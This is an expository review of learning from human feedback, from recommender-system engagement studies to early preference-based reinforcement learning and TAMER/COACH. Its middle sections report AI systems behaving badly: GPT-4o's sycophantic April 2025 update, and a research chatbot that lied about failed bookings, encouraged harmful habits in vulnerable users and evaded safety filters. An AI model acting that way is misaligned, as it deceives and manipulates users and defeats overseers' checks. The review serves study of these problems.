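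YouTube responded by surveying viewers. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its system in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, which it measured using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos with four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer the surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict how they would have responded and checks its predictions against real answers held back from training. The model is in effect a reward model, fitted to absolute ratings instead of comparisons.

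Surveys also could not identify every video that YouTube did not want to recommend, since some viewers may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube therefore trains another model on the judgments of human evaluators, who follow published guidelines on accuracy and harm, and demotes videos that score badly. YouTube says that this reduced viewing of such videos through recommendations in the United States by 70 per cent among people who did not subscribe to the channels. With this step, the company applies its own standard in addition to measuring what each viewer wants.

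Better recommendations do not always reduce viewing time. When YouTube demoted sensational tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. All these figures come from the company, which has an interest in showing that responsible recommendations are also good for business.

### Why engagement can rise while users lose

The usual warning about engagement optimisation assumes that people's behaviour is an imperfect proxy for what they want, that optimising the proxy makes the mismatch worse, and that a system acting repeatedly on the same person may change what that person wants. These premises need separate evidence, because a system could serve people badly without changing what they want.

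*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the first premise with a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest wants another bowl, when the guest actually hopes someone will move the crisps out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right. A host who sees only how much people eat cannot distinguish these two cases.

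Their mathematical model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. At some random point, the reflective self no longer wants to continue, and it leaves the next time it has control. By then, the impulsive self has kept the user watching for an average of p / (1 − p) further items.

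Suppose someone wants ten videos per visit on average. Each wanted video is worth 1.5 units, unwanted ones are worth nothing, and every video takes up time worth 1 unit elsewhere. Without the impulsive self, the visit is worth 10 × (1.5 − 1) = 5 units. If p is 0.8, the person also watches four unwanted videos on average, so the visit lengthens to 14 videos and its value falls to (10 × 1.5) − 14 = 1. If the platform had instead found better content and the person wanted all 14 videos, the visit would be just as long but worth 7. A company that measures only session length sees the same improvement in both cases.

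If p rises to 0.9, the person can expect nine unwanted videos and a net loss of 4 units. The reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the site. Engagement can therefore climb steadily and then collapse when users quit. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy. They argue that even a well-meaning company can make this mistake if it infers preferences directly from behaviour, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to prevent it.

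The second premise follows from the number of items a recommender system can choose from. If an editor picks ten videos by hand, one misleading thumbnail does limited damage. A system that searches billions of videos for the highest predicted click rate will find the most misleading thumbnails and show them widely, which also encourages people to make more. Over-optimisation of a reward model works the same way. In the model, extra engagement can help or harm users, depending on whether it comes from items they value or items they find hard to resist.

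### Simulating a change in preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known argument for the third premise. An algorithm that maximises clicks can get them by showing people things they already like, or by making people more predictable, since predictable people are easier to satisfy. It can learn to do the second without any concept of persuasion, by finding that some sequences of recommendations lead to more clicks later.

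The argument holds only if training rewards later clicks as well as the next one, recommendations can shift people's tastes, and the algorithm tries enough different sequences of recommendations to find the ones that do. YouTube's stated aim of lengthening whole sessions shows that at least one large company optimised for more than the next view, but it doesn't establish the other two conditions.

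*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) tested the idea on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, initially near 130 degrees. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were around 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. Tastes moved according to a model from economics in which people drift towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, given what they expect to see.

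Carroll and colleagues studied one recommender that maximised immediate engagement and another that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole sequence of recommendations. They then asked how much users would have valued their choices if their tastes had stayed the same, or had developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Engagement by the user's current tastes | By original tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
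|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement by gathering users in one region of the circle. Their final choices had almost no value when judged by their original tastes. The myopic recommender also shifted users, but less, so myopic training reduces the problem without removing it.

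The penalised version was trained to score well by all three standards at once. Its good results on the last two are therefore unsurprising, but they show that the trade-off was feasible. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that random recommendations are a crude stand-in for how tastes would develop naturally.

Real companies cannot observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories. They then trained recommenders using this network in place of the simulated users. The penalised recommender did nearly as well with the simulated users as with the network. The network was much less accurate about the unpenalised recommender, estimating its total score across the three standards at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

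These experiments show that reinforcement learning will shift users' preferences when doing so increases reward and the training allows it. They don't show how often shifting preferences increases reward, because Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that it would. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much such shifting happens in practice.

### Evidence from real feeds

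*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

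The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets, the largest difference was in anger, at 0.75. After reading the algorithm's tweets, readers felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). They also felt angrier and slightly happier.

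When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the recent ones by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site. Together, these results are good evidence that engagement and stated preference can diverge, and that they did for political content, but they don't show that the algorithm served people badly in general.

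Milli and colleagues also reordered about twenty tweets for each person by what that person said they wanted. The reordered tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own group fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences are therefore a different proxy with its own problems. However, there were few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

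*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a study of the same site under its new name, suggests one way the divergence could grow. It found that the algorithm promoted content at odds with many users' values, especially those of Democrats. Democrats often replied to such posts to argue, and their replies may have led the algorithm to show them more of these posts. The study did not test this explanation causally.

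All of this concerns what appears in a feed. To find out whether a feed changes people, researchers need to vary it and measure them afterwards. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some consenting Facebook and Instagram users. According to Milli and colleagues, Guess's team measured hostility between political camps from two weeks to three months after the start and found no significant effect. A companion study found that reshared posts spread political news without detectably changing beliefs.

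Those results count against a large effect on political attitudes within three months. But the participants had already been using the algorithmic feed, so turning it off might not have reversed an earlier change. Everyone else was still using it, so the experiment could not measure any influence the algorithm had on what people wrote. A system could also change which videos someone enjoys without changing their hostility towards a political party.

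Later field experiments found that feed ranking had some effect on political attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days before the 2024 election. Showing them less or more partisan hostility changed their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions on some issues in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect, partly because people kept following the accounts they had found through it.

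This asymmetry may help explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no effect. Researchers still dispute whether ranking algorithms change people lastingly. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on hostility between parties, and a ten-day experiment is too short to show that a change will last. None of these experiments tested Russell's more specific claim that an algorithm learns to change people because changed people click more.

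### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a similar problem when it used feedback from the public to train ChatGPT, which by then had 500 million users a week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or good advice.

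OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night, it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The programmer Willison (2025) found that post "relatively thin" but welcomed the longer one of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

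According to the longer post, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the relative weights of these signals shape how the models behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them.

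The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and introduced fresher data. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so the size of that signal's contribution is unknown.

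The review process also failed. Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI had given the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a weak safeguard. OpenAI says it judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, along with side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on that measure, whether or not its answers have improved. The testers' doubts were more informative because they were not among the signals being optimised. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even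 when the metrics are good.

A thumbs-up is explicit feedback, because the user gives it deliberately, and it is an absolute rating on a two-point scale. Like a click, it records an immediate reaction from the person the system is trying to please. A paid judge who compares two answers to someone else's question has less reason to enjoy flattery in either.

### Training language models on simulated users

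Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied this kind of training experimentally in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then collected new ones. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels and so doesn't need pairs of answers to the same question.

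They chose four situations in which they expected trouble. In the first, the chatbot tried to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In the second, users with a harmful habit wanted encouragement, and the chatbot learned to give it. In the third, it learned to agree with extreme political opinions. In the fourth, users were undecided about something harmful, and it learned to leave out the drawbacks. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

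At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers. That is reasonable for the failed booking, because no user can see the error. But Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic for conversations about personal problems, where many people value hard truths, so they ran that situation again with a mixture of users. Even when only 2 per cent of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. A company checking average behaviour could easily miss the harmful encouragement.

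The chatbot could probably recognise vulnerable users more easily in the experiment than it could in reality. Williams and colleagues had another model write a background for each user, and told it to suggest that the vulnerable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Real people rarely give such clear signals in a single message, although a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations would have more evidence. The simulated ratings may also differ from real ones. The experiment therefore shows what this training can produce, but doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial products.

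It also suggests that a system can exploit differences between people without changing anyone's preferences. In the conversations about personal problems, the chatbot gave only one reply, so it had no time to change the user's preferences. It only had to learn which people would reward which answer.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give its makers false confidence. Filtering problematic conversations out of the training data with another language model worked better in some situations, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes scored better.

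## Preference-based reinforcement learning, 2011 to 2014

A recommender system that plans ahead still needs a number to maximise, and companies based it on clicks, time spent or star ratings. In 2011, a French group and a German group tried to train policies without such a number, using only judgements about which behaviour was better. Their papers appeared in the same conference volume. A group at Oregon State University published a different method in 2012.

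### Rewards that nobody can set

*Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), a longer version of the 2011 paper, argues that numerical rewards are often arbitrary. Its main example is a study that used reinforcement learning to plan chemotherapy. The study's designers gave the death of a patient a reward of −60. Their reward function also needed four thresholds and eight scores, and they noticed that the results depended strongly on these choices. Similarly, a corner in football is worth more than a throw-in and less than a goal, but nobody can say by how much.

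Experts often rank options without assigning them numerical values. Chess commentators, for example, mark moves on a scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. These marks show which moves are better, but not how much each one changes the chance of winning.

The French researchers Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag worked on swarms of small robots. A swarm's goal describes what the robots achieve together, so there is no obvious reward for a single robot, and nobody can demonstrate what one robot should do. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) compares the problem to designing an ant so that the colony performs a given task. Simulation offers little help, because the computation it requires grows faster than the number of robots and because real robots differ slightly from one another when they leave the factory. But an expert can watch two attempts and say which was better.

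These complaints were practical. A warning about dangerous systems appeared later, in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017), written by some of the same researchers. The survey lists reward hacking first among its reasons for avoiding hand-written rewards, citing a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Its example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt, and so learns to cover the dirt up.

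### Comparing doses for simulated patients

Fürnkranz and colleagues compare single actions. Their program starts with a random policy and a sample of situations. In each situation, it tries every available action several times, each time simulating the rest of the run under the current policy. These simulations are called roll-outs. If the roll-outs from one action are clearly better than those from another, the program records a preference for the first action in that situation.

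The program uses these records to train a separate predictor for each pair of actions. In a new situation, the new policy takes the action that gets the most votes from the predictors. The program then repeats the procedure with the new policy.

An earlier method by Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr also used roll-outs, but it learned from a situation only when one action was clearly better than all the others, which seldom happens when many actions are similar. Fürnkranz and colleagues tested both methods on balancing a pendulum with nine possible pushes. Their method could use 78 per cent of the situations, compared with 27 per cent for the older one. The program derived its preferences from the task's ordinary numerical reward, so the gain came from learning about second-best and third-best actions rather than from doing without a numerical reward.

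Their other test used the chemotherapy simulation. Two numbers describe a patient: the size of the tumour, Y, and the toxicity of the treatment so far, X. Each month for six months, the policy chooses a dose D of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1, and the patient's condition changes as follows:

change in Y = 0.15 × max(X, X₀) − 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

change in X = 0.1 × max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2 × (D − 0.5)

X₀ and Y₀ are the starting values, and a tumour that shrinks to zero does not return. If a patient starts with a tumour of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5, a month on the highest dose brings the tumour to 0.975 and the toxicity to 1.25, while a month on the lowest dose brings them to 2.055 and 0.17. The sum is 2.225 either way, so in that month the choice of dose only trades one harm for the other. To define a numerical reward, someone has to decide how much extra toxicity a given reduction in the tumour is worth.

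Fürnkranz and colleagues avoided setting an exchange rate between survival, tumour size and toxicity. They ranked a treatment in which the patient survives above one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, one treatment ranks higher only if it does at least as well on both final tumour size and the highest toxicity reached. All other pairs, including those in which the patient dies under both treatments, are left unranked, and the program learns nothing from them. A numerical reward cannot leave pairs unranked, because any two numbers can be compared.

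The rule was a few lines of code, so comparisons took almost no effort to produce. The program compared every pair of doses ten times in each situation, which made 60 comparisons per situation. It trained on 1,000 simulated patients, so even one situation per patient would require 60,000 comparisons in every round, more than any doctor could supply.

The researchers compared the learned policy with four policies that each gave a fixed dose and one that chose doses at random, using 200 new simulated patients. The learned policy had the lowest death rate, and no random mixture of the fixed doses did better on both tumour size and toxicity. The test shows that a program can learn a sensible treatment from partial comparisons. It doesn't show whether that treatment is better than one learned from numerical rewards, because it did not include a policy trained with the −60 reward.

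An expert would also find it difficult to compare actions directly because, as Wirth and colleagues point out, they would have to foresee each action's long-term consequences. The roll-outs remove this need by showing what happens next, but they require a simulator, which the designers of robot swarms did not have.

### Ranking whole demonstrations

In preference-based policy learning, Akrour and colleagues ask the expert to judge complete runs. The robot demonstrates a policy, and the expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones. A program fits a scoring function to all the rankings so far. The robot then searches for a policy with a high score and demonstrates it, and the cycle repeats.

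To score each run, the program first describes it using the robot's log of sensor readings and motor commands. It groups similar moments into clusters and records the fraction of the run that the robot spent in each cluster. The policy's parameters would not work as a description, because a tiny change to a neural network can make a robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else.

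Suppose that one cluster corresponds to moving freely, another to turning beside a wall, and a third to being stuck. A robot that divides its time 60, 30 and 10 per cent between them has the description u = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The score is a weighted sum,

J(u) = w·u

With weights of 2, 0 and −3, this run scores 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The program finds the clusters in the log and infers the weights from the rankings, so nobody has to name the clusters or decide which are good.

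The program finds the weights with a ranking support vector machine, the method Joachims had applied to search results. Akrour and colleagues say that learning to rank inspired their approach, and in their next paper they name Joachims's RankSVM as the algorithm. Search ranking is therefore a documented source for preference-based reinforcement learning and, through Akrour's papers, is indirectly connected to the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues could have taken only the general plan of fitting a score to ranked behaviour from this earlier work, because they used the Bradley–Terry model instead of a support vector machine.

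Between demonstrations, the program makes random changes to the policy's parameters, the robot runs each variant alone, and the program keeps the best. Clusters that no earlier run visited have a weight of zero, so the score does not reward trying anything new. The program therefore adds a bonus to the score for runs that differ from previous ones. The bonus grows after a demonstration that beats all the others and shrinks after failures.

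Akrour and colleagues chose two tasks relevant to robot swarms. In one, a robot had to reach a target in a maze where its infra-red sensors gave similar readings in different places. In the other, two robots had to synchronise their movements, although each could barely distinguish its partner from an obstacle. The researchers wanted the expert to provide only a few dozen to a couple of hundred rankings, so it was important to choose each demonstration well.

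### Choosing what to show next

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), short for active preference-based reinforcement learning, replaced the bonus with a more principled rule. After each demonstration, the expert says only whether it was better than the best one so far.

After a few answers, many different sets of weights are still consistent with everything the expert has said. For each possible new run, the rule calculates how good the better of two runs would be, averaged over all those weights:

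expected utility of selection = average over w of max(w·u_new, w·u_best)

Suppose two equally plausible sets of weights remain, and the best run so far scores 5 under both. Run A would score 6 under both. Run B would score 9 under one and 1 under the other, an average of 5. The rule selects B, even though A has the higher average, because the robot can return to its previous best if the expert dislikes B. Showing B therefore leads to 9 or 5, an average of 7, whereas showing A leads to 6.

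The rule comes from research on recommender systems, where Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier studied it in 2010 as a way to choose which products to offer a customer, so that the customer's choice both serves them now and improves later recommendations. Their system has the user choose explicitly, unlike the systems that learn from clicks.

Averaging over all possible weights is impractical when there are many clusters, so APRIL uses two fits. One assumes that the expert will prefer the new run, and the other assumes that the expert will prefer the old one. Each fit gives a single set of weights, w⁺ or w⁻, and a number F that is larger when the assumed answer is harder to reconcile with the previous answers. The program then selects the policy with the highest average, over its simulated runs, of

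(w⁺·u_new) / F(w⁺) + (w⁻·u_best) / F(w⁻)

Dividing by F gives less influence to the less plausible answer. In an artificial test with up to 100 dimensions, this approximation performed nearly as well as the full rule, though its advantage over random selection shrank as the number of dimensions grew.

The researchers tested APRIL on a 12-month version of the chemotherapy simulation and on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In both tests, they simulated the expert with a formula. For the car, the preferred run was the one that reached the top soonest, or came closest to it. For the patients, the preferred treatment was the one with the lowest sum of final tumour size and toxicity. Adding the two sets an exchange rate between them, which Fürnkranz and colleagues had refused to do.

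APRIL received one yes-or-no answer per round and, averaged over 101 runs, matched inverse reinforcement learning on both tasks after about 15 rounds. Inverse reinforcement learning needed only two rounds for the patients and about seven for the car, but it started with an expert's demonstration of the task. A general-purpose optimisation algorithm given the same opportunities never caught up. APRIL needed very few answers, though the answers it received contained no mistakes.

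### Judges who make mistakes

In APRIL, one wrong answer permanently removes the correct weights from consideration, because the selection rule considers only weights that are consistent with every answer. Akrour and colleagues knew that experts would be inconsistent, but argued that some set of weights would always fit the answers because there were far fewer answers than clusters. This keeps the calculation from failing, though weights that fit a wrong answer may still be misleading.

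In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues addressed the problem of users' mistaken answers. The program presents pairs of solutions, the user picks the better one, and the program estimates both what the user values and how far to trust the user's judgement. When an answer conflicts with a possible set of weights for the user's preferences, a program that allows for errors can treat those weights as less likely instead of impossible, so later answers can restore them. The abstract reports that the method needed only a handful of interactions. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag also tried this style of training on a small physical robot.

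In a poster for their 2014 paper, Akrour and colleagues in France present the method as a new way of programming. They say people programmed computers with specifications in the 1970s and with examples in the 1990s, and would program them in the 2010s by judging what the computer proposes. They list work on image rendering and robotics, along with Joachims's research on information retrieval, as parts of the same movement.

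By 2014, the group's work contained all six ingredients of the modern method in some form. Most of them, including fresh judgements of each new policy, were already present in 2011. APRIL then improved how queries were chosen, and the 2014 paper accounted for the judge's errors.

### Short clips and a hidden target

A complete run can take a long time to watch. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli showed the expert two short clips that started from the same situation and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. A clip lasted 10 or 20 steps in most of their tests, but 300 steps, or a few seconds of riding, in the test of balancing a bicycle.

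Their method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind. To measure how far a clip is from the target, the program imagines what the target policy would have done from the same start. It then adds up the differences in situation and action at every step. If d₁ and d₂ are the expected distances of the two clips from the target, then

P(expert prefers clip 1) = Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and σ sets how noisy the expert's choices are. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment uses the same link function, although Wilson and colleagues took it from a 2005 paper on preference learning by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani. If σ is 1 and the clips are 2 and 3 units from the target, the expert prefers the closer clip 84 per cent of the time.

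The program uses Bayesian inference to estimate the target policy. It starts with a broad probability distribution over possible policies, then raises or lowers each policy's probability according to how well that policy predicts the expert's answers. No formula gives the resulting distribution, so the program draws a large sample of policies from it and, at the end, selects the most probable one in the sample. Inferring the target already produces a policy, so the method never fits a reward function or runs a separate stage of reinforcement learning.

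Wilson and colleagues propose two ways to choose the clips. In the simpler one, query by disagreement, the program draws a starting situation and two plausible policies. If the policies behave differently enough from that start, it shows the expert a clip of each. Otherwise, it tries another start. The threshold is a distance of about 1.64 units between the clips when σ is 1. At that distance, under the model, a clip that matches the target exactly would beat the other about 95 per cent of the time. The threshold also spares the expert from judging clips that look almost the same.

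The more selective method, expected belief change, estimates how much each possible answer would change the probabilities of the policies and weights those changes by how likely each answer is. Suppose that four policies are equally plausible and the expert never errs. If two policies predict a preference for clip 1 and two for clip 2, either answer eliminates two policies and doubles the probability of the others from ¼ to ½. The four changes of ¼ add up to 1. If three policies predict clip 1 and one predicts clip 2, the expected change is 0.75. If all four agree, it is 0. The program therefore asks the question that divides the policies evenly.

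Choosing comparisons by expected belief change favours informative pairs of clips, whether or not either clip shows good behaviour, while APRIL selects runs that might themselves be the new best. Akrour and colleagues describe learning an accurate score as only a means to a competent policy. Their rule can save effort by not investigating bad behaviour, but the learner may then know little about that behaviour.

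Wilson and colleagues tested their methods on the mountain car, the bicycle, a pole balanced on a cart, and the acrobot, a two-link robot that swings itself into a handstand. An automated expert compared each clip with a hand-designed target policy and answered with some random error. The program learned all four tasks, even when it chose clips at random.

The benefit of choosing which clips to compare varied widely between tasks. On the mountain car, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones, because random pairs often showed nearly identical behaviour. On the acrobot, 25 random questions were enough, so there was little room for improvement. On the bicycle, the researchers had restricted the starting positions to those near balance, because a fall was inevitable from most others. Even random pairs then separated good riders from bad ones. Query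 selection helps most when informative pairs are rare, so its benefit on one task is weak evidence of its benefit on another.

The automated expert also gave the method an advantage because it answered according to the same distance formula that the program assumed, which a person would not do. Someone might consider two backflips equally good even if one starts half a second later, but they would look very different in a step-by-step comparison. Wirth and colleagues criticise the distance function on similar grounds, noting that a meaningful one is hard to define in many tasks and requires a lot of knowledge about the task.

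### The field in 2017

The survey by Wirth and colleagues, published in December 2017, sorts the methods by what they learn from preferences. Wilson's method infers a policy directly, Fürnkranz's learns to predict which of two actions is better, and Akrour's learns a numerical score, which the survey calls a utility function.

In 2013 and 2014, Robert Busa-Fekete and colleagues showed that learning without a score that extends to new behaviour takes many comparisons. Their method treats each policy as an option in a duelling-bandit problem and compares pairs of policies through the runs they produce. Unlike Wilson's, it doesn't need a measure of distance. But comparing two policies gives no information about a third, so every new policy requires new comparisons.

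By 2017, comparisons of trajectories were the most widely used form of feedback. Wirth and colleagues consider them the least demanding for the expert, who can judge results without knowing which actions caused them, but the program then has to work out the causes. If a robot crosses a room quickly and knocks over a chair, a single judgment of the run does not show how the expert weighed the speed against the chair. The problem is worse when two runs start from different situations, because the expert may prefer one only because it had the easier start. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such comparisons in practice.

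The most common scores were weighted sums of features, and the tasks were small. The simulated patient and the mountain car were each described by two numbers. Wilson's policies had between 12 and 100 adjustable parameters and used features chosen by hand in advance, such as the car's position, its speed and products of the two. APRIL's neural networks had 37 and 397 parameters.

Akrour's clusters did not need hand-picked features, but recording only the time spent in each cluster discards the order of events. A robot that picks up an object and then puts it down has the same description as one that does the reverse. The number of clusters can also grow exponentially with the complexity of the sensor data, which was manageable for a robot with a few infra-red sensors but would not have been for one that learned from camera images.

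The use of simulated judges also limits the evidence. Code supplied the preferences in the tests of APRIL and of Wilson's method, and in the chemotherapy experiment by Fürnkranz and colleagues. The APRIL researchers used code to make their results reproducible, and it let them average over a hundred runs. But if code can compare any two attempts at a task, somebody could usually have written a reward for that task too. The motive for learning from preferences was that experts can rank behaviour they cannot score or demonstrate, and these experiments did not test that assumption.

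## Robots taught by scores, corrections and chosen questions

Most early tests of preference-based reinforcement learning used code in place of a human judge. Other researchers had already had people train learning machines, but few asked them for comparisons. Instead, the trainers pressed buttons, gave scores or pushed a robot's arm onto a better path.

### Approve or disapprove

In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) presented TAMER, a method inspired by animal training. A person watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The agent learns to predict this signal from features of the situation and the action, and takes the action with the highest predicted signal.

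If f is the list of features and w the list of weights, the prediction is w·f. After a signal h, the weights change as follows:

new w = w + step size × (h − w·f) × f

As in Elo's update, the change is proportional to the difference between the actual and predicted feedback. If the trainer gives no feedback, nothing changes, because the trainer may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

The agent tries to maximise the next signal rather than the total over time. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's later effects. Someone who disapproves of a badly placed Tetris piece is thinking of the rows it will block. An agent that maximises the total can also learn to repeat a loop. If a trainer gives 10 points for each step towards a door and deducts 5 for each step away, the agent can pace back and forth and earn 5 points per round trip. MacGlashan,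 Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, report that earlier researchers often saw such loops when they treated human feedback as an ordinary reward.

After two practice runs each, nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris by giving it feedback. Their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. One earlier program that learned without a trainer had needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. But programs that practised for thousands of games eventually did far better, and one cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers stopped by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

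TAMER's trainers did not have to be good at the task. In a test of *Deep TAMER* (2017), a version for more complex inputs, nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play a bowling video game. Every agent matched or beat its trainer's own average score.

### When praise turns into scolding

TAMER assumes that an action deserves roughly the same signal whenever it occurs. Knox and Stone suspected this was wrong, because trainers probably raise their standards as the agent improves, but they had not tested it.

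MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog's moves followed a script. In the first two rounds, it crossed the forbidden squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, it always took the detour. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

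Participants' feedback on the first step of the detour averaged 9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the forbidden squares, −18.3 if it had taken the detour before, and −10.8 if it had taken the best route. They praised the dog for the same step when it was an improvement on its earlier behavior and scolded it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function:

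A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total reward it can expect if it follows that policy from s onwards. The advantage is Q(s, a) minus V(s), which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

Suppose crossing the squares is worth 1, the detour 2 and the best route 3. While the dog nearly always crosses the squares, V is about 1, so the detour gets feedback of about 2 − 1 = +1. Once the dog nearly always takes the best route, V is about 3, so the detour gets about 2 − 3 = −1. Feedback for the best route falls from about +2 to about 0, because the trainer has come to expect it. No fixed reward for the detour can match both signals, and a reward function fitted to the average feedback would depend on how long the dog spent at each stage.

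The advantage function explains the change from praise to scolding, but not all of the results. A dog that takes the detour every time is doing as well as usual, so its advantage is zero, yet participants scolded it, perhaps because they had seen examples of good dogs and knew there was a shorter route. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour against the trainer's desired policy. That would explain the scolding, but not the praise for a detour that was still not the best route, so people probably judge a dog against both its usual behaviour and the policy they want.

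COACH, the method MacGlashan and colleagues propose, uses each signal to directly raise or lower the probability of the agent's recent actions, without fitting a reward function. They tested it on a small, camera-equipped wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each.

TAMER learned only three of these behaviours and tended to forget them. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, so TAMER learned to predict a large reward for staying. When the trainer later gave a single reward, it was smaller than predicted, and TAMER lowered its prediction so far that the robot drove forward instead. With COACH, any reward makes the rewarded action more likely.

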